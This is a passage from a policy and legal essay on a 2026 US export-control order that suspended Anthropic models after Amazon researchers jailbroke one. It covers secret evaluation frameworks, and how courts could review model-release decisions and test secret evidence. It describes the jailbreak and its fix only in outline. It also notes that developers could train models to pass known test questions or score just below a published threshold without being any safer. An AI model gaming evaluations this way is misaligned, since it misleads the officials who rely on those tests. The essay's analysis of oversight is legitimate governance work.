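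These tests show that Amazon's researchers got nothing special out of Fable, but they don't show that nobody could. Zvi Mowshowitz is scathing about the order in his blog post *The Once And Future Fable #3*, but he repeats the best counter-argument he had heard, which is that if a bear gets out of its cage and eats two flowers, people worry because it is loose, even though it has not attacked anyone yet.

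Mowshowitz suggests an experiment to settle whether the jailbreak adds risk. Testers would take real, unpatched software with a flaw that Mythos could find and exploit but Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 could not. Someone who did not know where the flaw was would attack the software using Fable and Amazon's technique, while others tried with the two weaker models. If the person using Fable did better, that would show it does. Anthropic stated that the technique had exposed no capabilities unique to Mythos, but it did not describe a test like this.

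More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter against the order. Moussouris acknowledged that the colleagues who signed it with her had not read Amazon's report, so the letter is better evidence of how much defenders valued the models than of how serious the jailbreak was.

### How the department lifted the order

Anthropic sent engineers to Washington, and its staff met officials almost daily. A US official told Axios that the company wanted to prove it had already solved the problem. But the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the model-testing body within the Commerce Department, judged Anthropic's first changes inadequate.

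On 26 June, Lutnick allowed more than 100 American institutions to use Mythos 5 again, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). He wrote in a letter that the talks had "yielded significant progress" and that "appropriate safeguards are in place" for these users, but Wingrove and Metz could not find out what Anthropic had done to satisfy him. He did not mention Fable 5, which stayed offline. Restoring Mythos 5 first, though it was the less protected model, would make sense if he trusted its users and feared misuse by the public, but he did not give this reason in the letter.

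He withdrew the controls on both models on 30 June, and Anthropic published most of the technical explanation. It had trained a new classifier that blocked Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases but also flagged harmless coding and debugging requests more often. The figure applies to one technique, so it is weak evidence about other ways round the safeguards.

Anthropic also reported that CAISI's researchers had tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If CAISI thought this about the old safeguards, its view is hard to reconcile with an emergency order based on their weakness. CAISI may have considered them strong overall but still wanted one gap closed, which would fit the official's account that it rejected the first changes. A short public statement from CAISI would have clarified its view.

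Lutnick's letter lifting the controls listed three commitments by Anthropic: to look for and address security risks, to work with the government on standards for current and future releases, and to report malicious activity. Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), a law firm's analysis, quotes Lutnick's warning that the department might reimpose the controls if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. The letter gave no criteria for reimposing them and did not promise notice, a hearing or an appeal.

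It still explained more than the first letter, because Anthropic knew what it had promised in return for getting its models back. But none of the three commitments mentions foreign military intelligence, the only risk Lutnick had named on 12 June. Fox Business noted that his post on X also did not say which changes had persuaded officials.

### What a written statement would have settled

A written statement could have settled whether the government tested Fable before it acted. On 14 July, Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told a House committee that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on "our evaluation of the risks of the dissemination of the model". S&P Global reports that, when lawmakers asked whether his own bureau had done the analysis, he pointed to CAISI. He also said that is-informed letters do not need formal approval from the State, Defense and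 Energy departments, which review licence applications. He described the controls as a step towards objective standards across government (Swift, 2026, *Export limits on Anthropic LLMs a step toward industry standards*).

Kessler's testimony carries more weight than anonymous briefings, but it matters when the evaluation took place. A White House official told Politico that the NSA had looked at Amazon's findings before the order. Another official told Axios that the government had run its own tests "once it became apparent that the issue needed to be addressed". Neither account shows that anyone in government had tried the technique on Fable, or on competing models, before Lutnick sent his letter. The department could have settled this by dating the tests and naming the models. If the tests came later, the *Chenery* rule, where it applies, would bar government lawyers from using them to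 defend the original order.

A written statement would also have shown which of the competing reasons the department relied on, and therefore what Anthropic had to do. It could have clarified the argument about other companies' models. An official told Axios that the administration did not consider those models national security threats because they did not surpass the bar set by Mythos. Anthropic replied that the same models could do everything in Amazon's report. Both could be true, because the official was comparing the models' full abilities, while Anthropic was comparing the other models with what one jailbreak had produced. The department would have had to say whether it had evidence that the jailbreak gave access to Mythos's full abilities, or only feared that it might.

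A statement would have done less to settle what people said on the phone. In a letter from the Office of Rep. Liccardo, four members of Congress asked Lutnick when officials first raised their concerns, whether they had asked for a voluntary pause, and whether they had given Anthropic a chance to fix the problem. Written answers would have given Anthropic specific claims to dispute, but only notes or recordings of the calls could show who was right. Officials may have believed they were pleading with Anthropic while Amodei heard an ultimatum.

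People would also still have disagreed about how much risk to accept. Anthropic suspected that no developer could yet prevent every jailbreak, and warned that recalling models over narrow jailbreaks would essentially halt new releases across the industry. The department could have explained in response how serious a jailbreak must be before it acts. Critics might then have called its threshold too low, but other developers would have known what the threshold was.

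A statement would have let the public compare the department's stated reasons for the order with its response the next time someone jailbroke a competitor's model, though it could not have proved that hostility towards Anthropic played no part.

### The case for acting first

The best defence of the order is that officials could not safely wait for a full explanation. If the jailbreak had given the public access to Mythos's capabilities, attackers could have used them within hours. The government could restore a model it had withdrawn by mistake, but could not undo an attack on a hospital or power grid. Publishing the technique while Fable was still online might have helped attackers. Anthropic itself had said the government should be able to block unsafe models, but only through a fair and transparent process set out in statute.

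Even Mowshowitz thinks the White House needs the power to take a model like Fable offline and deserves some deference when it claims an emergency. In *The Once And Future Fable #2*, he argues that Anthropic should have taken the model down when officials insisted and continued the argument afterwards. He also warns that the company may be wrong next time.

This justifies a short order on a Friday afternoon, but not 18 days without a fuller explanation. The EU's rule for urgent measures similarly postpones the company's hearing but does not cancel it. Once Anthropic had switched the models off, attackers could no longer use the jailbreak on them. Officials might still have had good reason to keep the technique from the public, because Fable was due to return and other models might have had similar weaknesses. But they had little reason to keep their concern from Anthropic, which already had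 Amazon's report.

The department could also have told the public more without revealing the technique. A page of guidance could have covered the points Just Security suggested it publish: the nature of the threat, the steps needed to address it and the likelihood that other models had the same problem.

Its silence may also have weakened the American lead in AI that the administration wanted to protect. In August, a group of senators warned that customers might switch to Chinese models if a "black-box" government process could suddenly cut off American ones. The *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (Office of Sen. Gillibrand, 2026) notes that one Chinese AI lab's share price roughly doubled after the June suspension. The shares may have risen for other reasons. An explanation would not have brought Fable back sooner, but customers could have learned from it whether the danger was specific to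 Fable or might also lead to the suspension of the next model they used.

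## How a release decision can avoid the duty to give reasons

Anthropic had little chance of making the Commerce Department explain the June order in court, because Congress has exempted export controls from most of the Administrative Procedure Act. Officials can also avoid the ordinary duty to give reasons by judging models against a classified standard, asking a company to hold a model back instead of ordering it to, or using a power that belongs to the President or has no legal standard attached. In each case, the developer still has a few legal claims, but they are hard to win.

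### The exemption for export controls

A section of ECRA, 50 U.S.C. § 4821, exempts officials' functions under the Act from sections 551, 553 to 559 and 701 to 706 of the APA. These include nearly every APA provision a developer would want to use. Because section 555(e) doesn't apply, the APA does not require the department to state its grounds when it refuses an application. The department also doesn't have to warn a company before withdrawing a licence, as section 558(c) would otherwise require. And without section 706, a developer can't rely on *State Farm* to ask a judge to set a decision aside as arbitrary. Congress put a similar exemption in the Export Control Act of 1949.

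The list leaves out section 552, the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), which lets anyone request government records. But FOIA only covers existing documents, so a request can't uncover reasons that nobody wrote down. ECRA also keeps most licensing information confidential unless the commerce secretary decides that releasing it is in the national interest.

Under the department's regulations, a company whose licence application is about to be denied is entitled to far more explanation than one that receives an is-informed letter.

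| | Intended licence denial (15 C.F.R. § 750.6) | Is-informed letter (15 C.F.R. § 744.22(b)) |
|---|---|---|
| Timing | Before the denial becomes final | When the new requirement begins, possibly by phone, with written notice within two working days |
| Explanation | The reasons, the legal basis and, as far as national security and foreign policy allow, the specific considerations | That the company needs a licence because of an unacceptable risk of a listed use or user |
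| Way to fix the problem | Any changes that would lead the department to reconsider | None required |
| Chance to reply | 20 days | None required |

If Heron's developer received an is-informed letter, it could apply for the licence and wait for the department to explain any intended denial. But the regulations allow up to 90 days for a decision on an application, and the June order lasted only 18 days. The developer could also appeal within 45 days to the under secretary in charge of export controls. In June that was Kessler, who would have been reviewing a letter from Lutnick, his superior.

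This gap usually causes less trouble. HSF Kramer mentions letters the department sent to the chip company Nvidia in 2025 about exports to China. Nvidia could guess the concern from the destination and keep selling the same chips in America.

### Whether using a model is an export

The exemption covers only what officials do under ECRA, which is mainly about exports. If letting someone chat with a model is not an export, the department may have had no power to issue the June order.

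Under the export regulations, a company exports an item by sending it out of the country. It also makes a "deemed export" if it releases technology or source code to a foreign national inside the United States. If Anthropic gave a Canadian engineer in San Francisco the weights of Mythos 5, that would probably count as a release. An ordinary user types a prompt and reads the answer while the model stays on a server, so she never sees the weights or the source code.

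The Harvard Law Review's essay on the order says calling this a release is "a considerable stretch." In a 2016 rule, the department explained that briefly seeing an item is not necessarily a release, and that potential access is not a release because it does not reveal the underlying technology. The department's long-standing treatment of cloud software supports the same conclusion.

The department's best reply is that access to a model allows distillation, in which someone sends the model a huge number of questions and trains another model on the answers. Anthropic has accused Chinese laboratories of doing this, so it could hardly deny that access can leak a model's abilities. The essay responds by comparing distillation to recovering source code from object code, the version of a program that a computer runs. Engineers can sometimes do this, yet the regulations exclude object code from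 deemed exports. It is hard to see why the possibility of slow reconstruction should matter for a chatbot but not for an ordinary program.

Rozenshtein has raised the narrower theory that an individual answer could be controlled technology if it contained information necessary to develop a controlled item. This theory might justify blocking answers about missile guidance, for example, but it fits the June order badly because Lutnick's letter named two whole models and no particular answers.

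The critics' case also has a weak point. The regulations do not cover published software, and the essay suggests that Fable 5 might qualify because it was so widely available. But if people who chat with Fable receive none of its software, then Anthropic did not publish the software by letting them chat. A challenger would struggle to show both that users receive none of the software and that Anthropic published it.

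Lutnick might have done better with a neighbouring rule, 15 C.F.R. § 744.6, which restricts the "support" Americans may give to foreign military intelligence. Support includes services, so the department would not have had to show a release. It would still have had to connect the service to military intelligence, which is difficult when the order covers every foreigner. The department could not rely on its list of controlled items either. A rule from January 2025 would have added the weights of some advanced models to that list, but the Trump administration rescinded it that May.

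Under the rules as they stood in June, the critics have the better argument. That might be enough to win an ordinary APA case, since *Loper Bright* requires judges to read statutes for themselves. But *Loper Bright* rests on section 706, which does not apply to export controls. A challenger must therefore show something closer to an obvious breach of the law, so a court could let a doubtful reading of "export" stand.

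### A standard that outsiders cannot read

Ten days before the June order, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which has a classified threshold and lets developers voluntarily give the government 30 days of access. Under the executive order's text in the Federal Register, the director of the NSA consults other officials before designating a covered model. The developer and the government then choose together which "trusted partners" get early access.

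The 30 days come before the partners get the model, although people often describe them as a review before public release. Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* points out that the order sets no limit on how long the partners' early access may last. The government and a developer could in theory restrict a model to the partners indefinitely.

Just Security argues that the President had to disclaim mandatory licensing, because the order cites no statute that would support it and the courts would soon have blocked it. The disclaimer also helps to keep the system out of court. If a developer needs no permission, an agency that objects to its model has not refused a licence, so the APA's rules on refusing or withdrawing licences may never apply.

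Secrecy also removes a protection under FOIA, which requires agencies to publish their general rules and normally bars them from using an unpublished rule against someone who had no actual notice of it. FOIA exempts properly classified material, and the largest developers have seen the framework, so they have actual notice. A smaller developer might be able to use the publication rule, but only if it found out that officials had held its model back under an unclassified part of the framework.

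The agencies finished the framework by their deadline of 1 August. Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that the White House would not disclose what was in it, who had seen it or when companies would use it. Later that month, the NSA's deputy director said the agency wanted access to "all" AI models but did not say which companies were taking part, DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says*. On 10 September, CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that the framework was still unpublished, and Conner reported the same in mid-October.

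The non-profit group Protect Democracy has tried to obtain the secret US framework for evaluating AI models under FOIA. It sued on 1 September (*Office of the National Cyber Director Complaint*, 2026), and in a motion that month it asked the court to make four government bodies speed up their search for records (Protect Democracy, 2026). The four include the Commerce Department's export-control bureau but not the NSA, which decides whether a model crosses the threshold. Within two weeks the White House science office had released 132 pages. Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, found nearly everything of substance blacked out, although the pages did identify two officials involved in the discussions. The group's lead lawyer expected to agree a timetable for further releases.

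The system has meanwhile become more active. In *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, published on 6 December, VandeHei (2026) reported that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knew and occasionally delays their release. He wrote that the administration had "rejected or pulled back several models", but did not name them or give the reasons. If he is right, this is hard to reconcile with the White House's position that it does not approve releases. He compared the arrangement to a secret regulatory regime and wrote that it was not entirely clear why officials keep it secret.

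A government can classify a test and still let someone else check it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA director both sets the standard and applies it, so nobody outside can catch mistakes. It proposes that federally funded research centres with security clearance, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, assess the evaluation standards. It also calls for published criteria for choosing trusted partners. Officials would still make the final decision and keep the details of the tests secret. These changes would make a bad threshold easier to find, but developers still wouldn't be given reasons.

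The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) raises the separate concern that a voluntary system leaves gaps if major developers decline to take part. Officials therefore have a motive to press companies to join.

### Requests that are not orders

Under the APA, a court can generally review only "final agency action". In *Bennett v. Spear* (1997), the Supreme Court explained that an action is final if it completes the agency's decision-making and either determines rights or obligations or has legal consequences. If an official phones Heron's developer and asks it to wait a month, the developer may lawfully refuse, so the call has no legal consequences. If the developer agrees, the government can say that the company delayed its own product.

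The staged release of GPT-5.6 in June began with such a request. On 29 September, Trump obtained a broader promise when OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed a one-page AI safety accord at the White House. The companies accepted "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators, according to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026). Trump called the accord "morally binding", but a morally binding promise does not necessarily have legal consequences under *Bennett*.

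Courts sometimes look past the form of an agency's action. In *Army Corps of Engineers v. Hawkes* (2016), a company wanted to dig peat on land in Minnesota, and the Corps found that the land contained protected waters. The finding was not an order, but the opposite finding would have protected the company from government enforcement for five years. The Supreme Court allowed the company to sue. A developer could try a similar argument if the NSA formally "rejected" its model, but it would need to identify a legal consequence of the rejection. Fear that the Commerce Department might send an export-control letter next would probably not be enough.

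Companies can also challenge government pressure under the Constitution. In *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963), a Rhode Island commission wrote to book distributors about titles it considered unsuitable for young people. The commission could not ban books, but it mentioned in its letters that it could recommend prosecutions, and police officers later visited to ask what the distributor had done. One distributor stopped selling the listed books. The Supreme Court rejected the state's claim that the commission only gave advice, and ruled that the scheme was unconstitutional censorship.

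The Court returned to the question in *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024). Maria Vullo, New York's insurance regulator, had allegedly pressed companies to stop doing business with the NRA, a gun-rights group. The justices unanimously held that the NRA's account, if true, described unlawful coercion. They approved four considerations that lower courts use to tell persuasion from threats, which can also be applied to the request OpenAI received.

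| Consideration | Vullo, as the NRA alleged | The request to OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Wording and tone | She offered Lloyd's leniency if it stopped insuring gun groups | OpenAI described it as a request, and the exact words are not public |
| Power over the company | She could investigate and penalise insurers | The Commerce Department could require an export licence, and had just done so to Anthropic |
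| How the company understood it | Lloyd's agreed to cut its ties | Altman called the limited launch "bad news" but said OpenAI was working with the government |
| Mention of consequences | She linked leniency to the insurer's cooperation | OpenAI has not described any explicit threat |

Only the second row clearly favours a challenger. A court may also consider the implicit threat that the Center for American Progress sees in the June order. But *Bantam Books* and *Vullo* concern officials who suppress speech, and a request to delay a model because it can hack hospitals is not obviously aimed at anyone's opinions. The challenger's claim would be much stronger if officials made release conditional on changes to a model's political answers, which Conner fears they could do in secret.

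Someone also has to sue, and a developer that depends on the government's goodwill may prefer not to. Tech Policy Press' *Five questions the US government should answer* suggests that the laboratories probably think resisting would hurt them more than complying. The publishers in *Bantam Books* could sue because they could show that the distributor had stopped selling their books in response to the commission. Customers of an AI company may find such a link harder to show. In *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), social media users complained that officials had pressed platforms to remove posts, and the Supreme Court rejected the case because the users could not adequately trace the removals to the officials.

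### Decisions by the President, and decisions without a standard

Massachusetts lost a seat in the House of Representatives after the 1990 census because of how the Commerce Department had counted federal employees overseas. The state sued under the Administrative Procedure Act (APA), and in *Franklin v. Massachusetts* (1992) the Supreme Court held that the President is not an "agency" under that statute. The Court also held that the department's report was not final, because the President could still have it changed before sending the result to Congress. The state could bring constitutional claims, but it lost on them.

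*Dalton v. Specter* (1994) made such cases even harder. When opponents challenged the closure of the Philadelphia naval shipyard, the Court held that a claim that the President has misused a statute is not automatically a constitutional claim. If the statute leaves the choice to the President, judges cannot review how he makes it.

Congress could therefore remove much of the duty to give reasons by choosing who decides. If a statute let the commerce secretary withdraw Heron, the APA would apply unless Congress provided otherwise, but if it let the President withdraw Heron on the secretary's advice, a court might be unable to review either the advice or the decision under the APA. Executive Order 14409 instead has the director of the NSA designate the models. Although Trump signed the order, the NSA is an agency, so *Franklin* does not protect its designations, and the government would have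 to argue that they have no legal consequences.

An agency can also escape review if Congress has given courts no standard for judging its decision. In *Webster v. Doe* (1988), the CIA had dismissed a technician after he told the agency he was gay. The statute let the director dismiss anyone whenever he "shall deem" it necessary or advisable in the interests of the United States. The Supreme Court held that courts could not review the dismissal under the APA because the statute left the decision so completely to the director's judgment. But because Congress had not clearly barred constitutional claims, the Court allowed the technician to argue that his dismissal was unconstitutional.

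A court could review the decision to withdraw Heron under the imaginary test of "serious risk to critical infrastructure", because it could compare the evidence with that test. It would struggle to review a withdrawal under a statute that let an official withdraw any model "whenever he deems it advisable". Judges treat this exception to judicial review as narrow, and a decision does not fall within *Webster* merely because it concerns national security.

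### What a court can still decide

When the APA is unavailable, a developer can argue that an official acted *ultra vires*, meaning beyond the powers Congress gave. In *Changji Esquel Textile v. Raimondo* (2022), the Commerce Department had restricted exports to a Chinese textile company that it linked to forced labour in Xinjiang. The company argued that ECRA did not allow such restrictions on human rights grounds. The federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., considered the argument even though ECRA ruled out an APA claim. But the company had to show a clear breach of a specific and mandatory limit on the department's powers, and it could not.

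The Supreme Court confirmed how narrow this claim is in *Nuclear Regulatory Commission v. Texas* (2025), a dispute over a licence to store nuclear waste in west Texas. The challenger must show that the agency went entirely beyond its powers and broke a specific prohibition, not just that it misread its statute. The challenger must also have no other adequate route to court. The Court compared the claim to a "Hail Mary pass", a desperate long throw in American football that rarely succeeds.

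The June order might still have been open to challenge on this ground. Lutnick relied on 50 U.S.C. § 4817(b), which allows interim controls by "informing a person that a license is required". But it allows them for technology that the government has identified through a process in the same section, which must include a period for public comment. A challenger could argue that neither Fable 5 nor Mythos 5 had gone through that process. The government might answer that it had identified a broader category of AI technology years earlier, or that its power under § 744.22 was enough by itself. Even if the challenger was right, a judge might find that the government had skipped a required procedure rather than violated a prohibition.

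Constitutional claims survive more easily. A developer could argue that the government took away its business without due process, and may then be entitled to notice and a chance to answer at least the unclassified evidence. It could also rely on freedom of speech, as the mathematician Daniel Bernstein did in the 1990s when he challenged export rules that required a licence before he could put his encryption program online. A panel of the Ninth Circuit ruled in his favour in 1999. The court withdrew that opinion to rehear the case, but the government relaxed its rules before the rehearing took place. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), the Sixth Circuit also held that the First Amendment protects source code. Neither case settles whether that protection extends to a model's weights, which no human can read as an explanation of anything.

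A developer may do better by proving that officials punished it for its opinions. In August, the federal judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic over the Pentagon's decision to label it a supply-chain risk. She examined the officials' motive despite the claim of national security. She found that they had wanted to make a public example of the company for criticising the government, and had no "articulable basis" for believing it would sabotage its own model (Huamani, 2026, *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'*). But in a separate case in September, a divided appeals court in Washington accepted the Pentagon's security grounds for excluding Claude from its supply chain (Law360, *DC Circ. Denies Anthropic's Security Risk Suit Against DOD*). Anthropic has asked that court to reconsider (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*).

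### The Legion lawsuit

Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer, challenged the June order. The American legal-technology company, which has staff in Canada, sued the government in Washington on 23 June. It asked the judge to vacate the order and signalled that it would seek an injunction against enforcement, The Next Web (2026) reported. Legion said it had a contractual right to use Fable 5 and that the model was integral to its platform, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026).

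Legion claimed that the order went beyond ECRA, the APA and the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), the main statute behind American sanctions. § 4821 was an obstacle to the APA claim. IEEPA bars the President from restricting "informational materials", which Legion argued include Fable, but Lutnick had cited ECRA, which has no such limit. Legion's best argument was probably that using a model is not an export, and it would have had to meet the strict test in *Nuclear Regulatory Commission v. Texas*.

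Lutnick withdrew the order a week after Legion sued, and the court does not appear to have ruled since. The government could argue that a judge has nothing left to vacate, but giving a challenger what he wants does not always end a case. In *FBI v. Fikre* (2024), officials had taken an American citizen off the No Fly List and said they would not put him back on it based on the information they then had. The Supreme Court unanimously let his lawsuit continue because the government had not shown that it would not do the same thing again. Lutnick's warning that he might reimpose the controls would help Legion argue that its case should continue too. The government would reply that any new order would rest on different facts about a different set of safeguards.

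Anthropic never sued over the order, and got its models back in 18 days. HSF Kramer concludes that cooperation may bring faster and better results than litigation. That is sensible advice for one company, but if every developer follows it, the courts may never decide whether using a model is an export.

### The case for the exemptions, and against them

The encryption episode that VandeHei describes is the best recent argument for secrecy. In 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the NSA and CAISI that they were making unexpectedly fast progress on mathematics that could help break encryption. The administration asked them to pause that work, though it is unclear whether all of them did. Intelligence officials feared China might steal the research. If the government had published its reasons in the summer, it would have told every rival which line of research was promising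 months before it was ready to warn companies to upgrade their security. VandeHei calls this "smart, proactive thinking".

Defenders of the exemptions can also cite speed, which was the best defence of the June order, and diplomacy. Publishing a finding that a country's spies were using a model might expose the source of the information or upset a negotiation, and judges are poorly placed to assess either danger. Publishing a cyber threshold would also let a developer train a model to score just below it.

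Critics mostly accept that the government needs some power of this kind. Conner thinks Congress may have to let the President restrict a model temporarily, as long as the courts can review what he does. He objects to unchecked discretion, and imagines officials secretly choosing the Republican National Committee as a trusted partner before an election but not its Democratic counterpart. Protect Democracy's *Uncovering the Trump administration’s secret rules for AI model release* supports rigorous testing, but argues that an administration that has retaliated against AI companies should not expect blind trust. Just Security adds that the largest developers may be content with the arrangement, because they help write the rules and smaller competitors do not.

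The defenders' examples justify less secrecy than the law allows. In the encryption case, officials kept their reasons from the public and from China without needing to keep them from the companies, which knew the reasons because they had supplied most of the facts. In June, by contrast, Anthropic had to work out for itself what the government was worried about. The diplomatic argument is also weaker when an order takes a product away from Americans, as the June order did in practice. The need for speed is a good reason to explain a decision later. The export regulations already allow a similar, short delay, since officials who impose a licence requirement by phone must put it in writing within two working days. The department could give the company its reasons in that letter or in one soon after.

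## How a decision can be explained when the evidence is secret

An agency may want to explain a decision but be unable to safely disclose some of its evidence. Over decades of cases, mostly about terrorism, sanctions and foreign investment, courts and governments have found several ways to let someone test secret evidence without publishing it. In 2026, two American courts had to decide how much of this protection Anthropic was owed when the Pentagon excluded Claude from its supply chain as a security risk.

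### What may need protecting

Suppose the agency's file on Heron includes an intercepted message in which a foreign intelligence officer discusses using the model. If the agency shows the message to outsiders, the officer may find out and change phones, and the agency would then lose its source. Heron's developer has no other way to learn about the message.

The file might also contain the prompt that gets past Heron's safeguards. The agency has to keep that prompt from attackers, but not from the developer, which needs it to fix the problem. The developer may also have had the prompt before the agency did, as Anthropic had Amazon's report first in June.

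An agency needs to keep its test questions secret from the developer above all. A developer that has seen the questions can train its next model to handle them, and the model will then pass without being any safer. This can also happen by accident, if someone posts the questions online and the developer's software collects the page as training data. The agency can still describe its method, the number of tasks and the scores, and can hand over questions it no longer uses. The US government keeps much more than the questions secret in its classified benchmark, including the threshold.

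Finally, the file may contain trade secrets. The agency may have tested a competitor's unreleased model to show that no other model could attack the hospital software, and Heron's developer could learn the competitor's plans from the results. The agency might show those results only to outside lawyers and experts, as the European Commission does with confidential parts of its files.

Usually only part of a document is sensitive. American officials have to mark each paragraph of a classified document with its level of secrecy, so an agency can often remove the secret paragraphs and release the rest. There are five main techniques for explaining a decision that relies on the parts that stay secret.

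| Technique | Who sees the secret evidence | What Heron's developer can answer |
|---|---|---|
| The agency gives the developer the unclassified evidence or a gist | Officials only | Whatever it receives |
| A judge reads the file alone | Officials and the judge | The unclassified evidence |
| A cleared advocate acts for the developer | Officials, the judge and the advocate | The gist, while the advocate answers the rest |
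| The agency defends its decision on public evidence only | The secret evidence plays no part in the case | Everything the court relies on |
| An outside expert reads everything and publishes a conclusion | Officials and the expert | The published conclusion |

### Telling the developer as much as possible

In 2012 Ralls, an American company owned by two Chinese nationals, bought four small companies that planned to build wind farms in Oregon. The sites were in or near airspace that the US Navy used for training. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a group of departments that reviews foreign takeovers, restricted work at the sites, and President Obama then ordered Ralls to sell them. Ralls never saw the evidence. In *Ralls v. CFIUS* (2014), the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, held that the Constitution entitled the company to notice, access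 to the unclassified evidence and a chance to rebut it before the President decided.

The statute barred courts from reviewing the President's decision itself, but the judges in *Ralls* held that it didn't bar a claim about unfair procedure. A developer could therefore rely on the case even where it can't use the APA, but it would have to show that the government had taken away something the Constitution protects. Ralls already owned the wind-farm companies. A developer whose model the government withdraws also has an existing business, while one waiting for its first licence may have nothing comparable.

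*Ralls* does not entitle the developer to any of the classified evidence. Heron's developer would receive the log of the hospital tests and could object that the testers had given the model unrealistic help, but it might never learn that the intercepted message existed. If the agency had based its whole case on that message, the developer would receive almost nothing.

European judges have ruled that in some cases a government must disclose a minimum amount of information, however sensitive the file is. In *Secretary of State for the Home Department v AF (No 3)* (2009), British ministers had placed suspected terrorists under control orders, which restricted where they could go and whom they could meet. The House of Lords held that each man had to know enough about the allegations to give effective instructions to the advocate challenging them. General assertions were not enough if the case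 against him rested mainly on secret evidence.

Ministers then had to disclose more or give up an order, and they gave up at least two of the three orders. Lord Hoffmann had agreed with the result only because a European Court of Human Rights ruling left him no choice. He thought that ruling was wrong and might destroy a system that protected the public from terrorism.

The Court of Appeal applied the same standard to a company in 2010, when Bank Mellat, an Iranian bank, challenged a Treasury order that cut it off from Britain's financial sector. The court said the bank had to be told enough to refute the main allegations where it could, not merely deny them.

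In *ZZ* (2013), the EU's Court of Justice held that a man with French and Algerian nationality, whom Britain had refused to let back in, had to be told at least the "essence" of the grounds against him. The court distinguished the grounds from the evidence, so a government might withhold an informer's report but not the substance of the accusation. If a government withholds evidence or grounds without good cause, the court hearing the case has to decide it without them.

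A proper gist for Heron's developer might read: "Since January, a foreign intelligence service has used Heron to look for flaws in hospital software, through accounts registered in Europe." The developer could look for those accounts, check how Heron had responded and perhaps report that it had already closed them. It would still not know how the agency had found out.

Even a gist can expose a source. If only three people in the foreign service knew about the plan, any mention of it would put an informer at risk, and under the *AF* standard the agency would have to drop that ground. Officials also write the gist themselves, so the developer can't tell whether they have left out their doubts about the source. British courts don't require a gist in every dispute. In *Home Office v Tariq* (2011), the Supreme Court held that an immigration officer who claimed discrimination after losing his security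 clearance was not automatically entitled to one. A company that had only been refused a licence might not be entitled to one either.

### A judge reads the file alone

The US secretary of state can designate a foreign group as a terrorist organisation on classified evidence. If the group sues, the government shows that evidence to the judges but not to the group. The People's Mojahedin Organization of Iran, an opposition group, fought its designation in the D.C. Circuit for more than a decade. In 1999 the judges upheld the designation after asking only whether the secretary had enough support for her conclusion. They stressed that they were not deciding whether the material in the file was true.

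In 2001 the same court held that an affiliated group with a presence in the United States was entitled to notice, the unclassified evidence and a chance to respond, normally before the secretary decided. In 2010 it found that the department had shown the Mojahedin the unclassified evidence too late. The judges added that they had never had to decide whether to uphold a designation that depended on secret evidence, because the public evidence had been enough in the earlier cases. In 2012 the court set a deadline for a new decision, and Secretary of State Hillary Clinton took the group off the list.

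The court therefore enforced the procedure quite firmly but barely tested the secret evidence. A judge who reads a file alone can notice that a key document is missing or that a report doesn't support the claim officials base on it, but she will find it much harder to notice that a technical test was badly designed. If she asks for an explanation, it will come from the agency's own experts. She could appoint a neutral expert with security clearance, but American judges seldom appoint experts.

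### A cleared advocate acts for the excluded party

Britain has used special advocates since the late 1990s, at first in immigration and deportation cases. A special advocate is a barrister with security clearance who reads the secret evidence and represents a party in hearings that the party and its lawyers can't attend. The advocate argues for the release of more evidence and challenges the evidence that stays secret. The Justice and Security Act 2013 made this arrangement, called a closed material procedure, available in civil cases generally, so a British court could use it in a challenge to a decision about an AI model.

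The advocate can talk freely to the party only before reading the secret evidence. After that, the advocate needs the court's permission to ask a question about the case, and the government sees the question first. Suppose the advocate in the Heron case reads that the testers gave the model some source code. The developer's engineers could probably say within minutes whether a real attacker would have had that code, but the advocate can't ask them without revealing how the agency ran its test. Special advocates have complained for years that they receive documents late and can't realistically call their own expert witnesses. Both problems would matter more in a dispute about software than in one about where a suspect had travelled.

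Governments sometimes ask for secrecy they don't need. In the 2013 Bank Mellat case, the Treasury persuaded the UK Supreme Court to hold its first closed hearing. The judges said afterwards that the secret material had made no difference to their reasoning. A majority cancelled the Treasury's order against the bank because the Treasury had not justified singling out one bank for a risk that other Iranian banks also posed. A developer whose model was blocked while similar models stayed online could try the same argument.

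American courts have sometimes let a party's own lawyers read classified evidence if they have clearance. In *Parhat v. Gates* (2008), for example, cleared lawyers represented a Uighur prisoner at Guantánamo Bay. The D.C. Circuit found that the classified reports against him didn't show where their information came from, and it refused to treat claims as proven just because they were repeated. A company's own lawyers know its case much better than an advocate it has never met, though they still can't discuss the secrets with colleagues who lack clearance.

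### The agency relies on public evidence only

In 2024 Congress passed a law that would ban TikTok in the United States unless its Chinese parent company, ByteDance, sold it. When TikTok sued, the government gave the judges classified evidence that TikTok's lawyers could not see. In *TikTok v. Garland* (2025), the Supreme Court upheld the law and said it had relied only on the public record. That record covered how much data the app collected from 170 million American users and how Chinese law could force ByteDance to give that data to the Chinese government.

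Justice Gorsuch wrote separately that he was pleased the Court had not considered the classified evidence. He thought secret evidence in court raised "obvious constitutional concerns", because people normally have to see the evidence against them to show that it is untrue.

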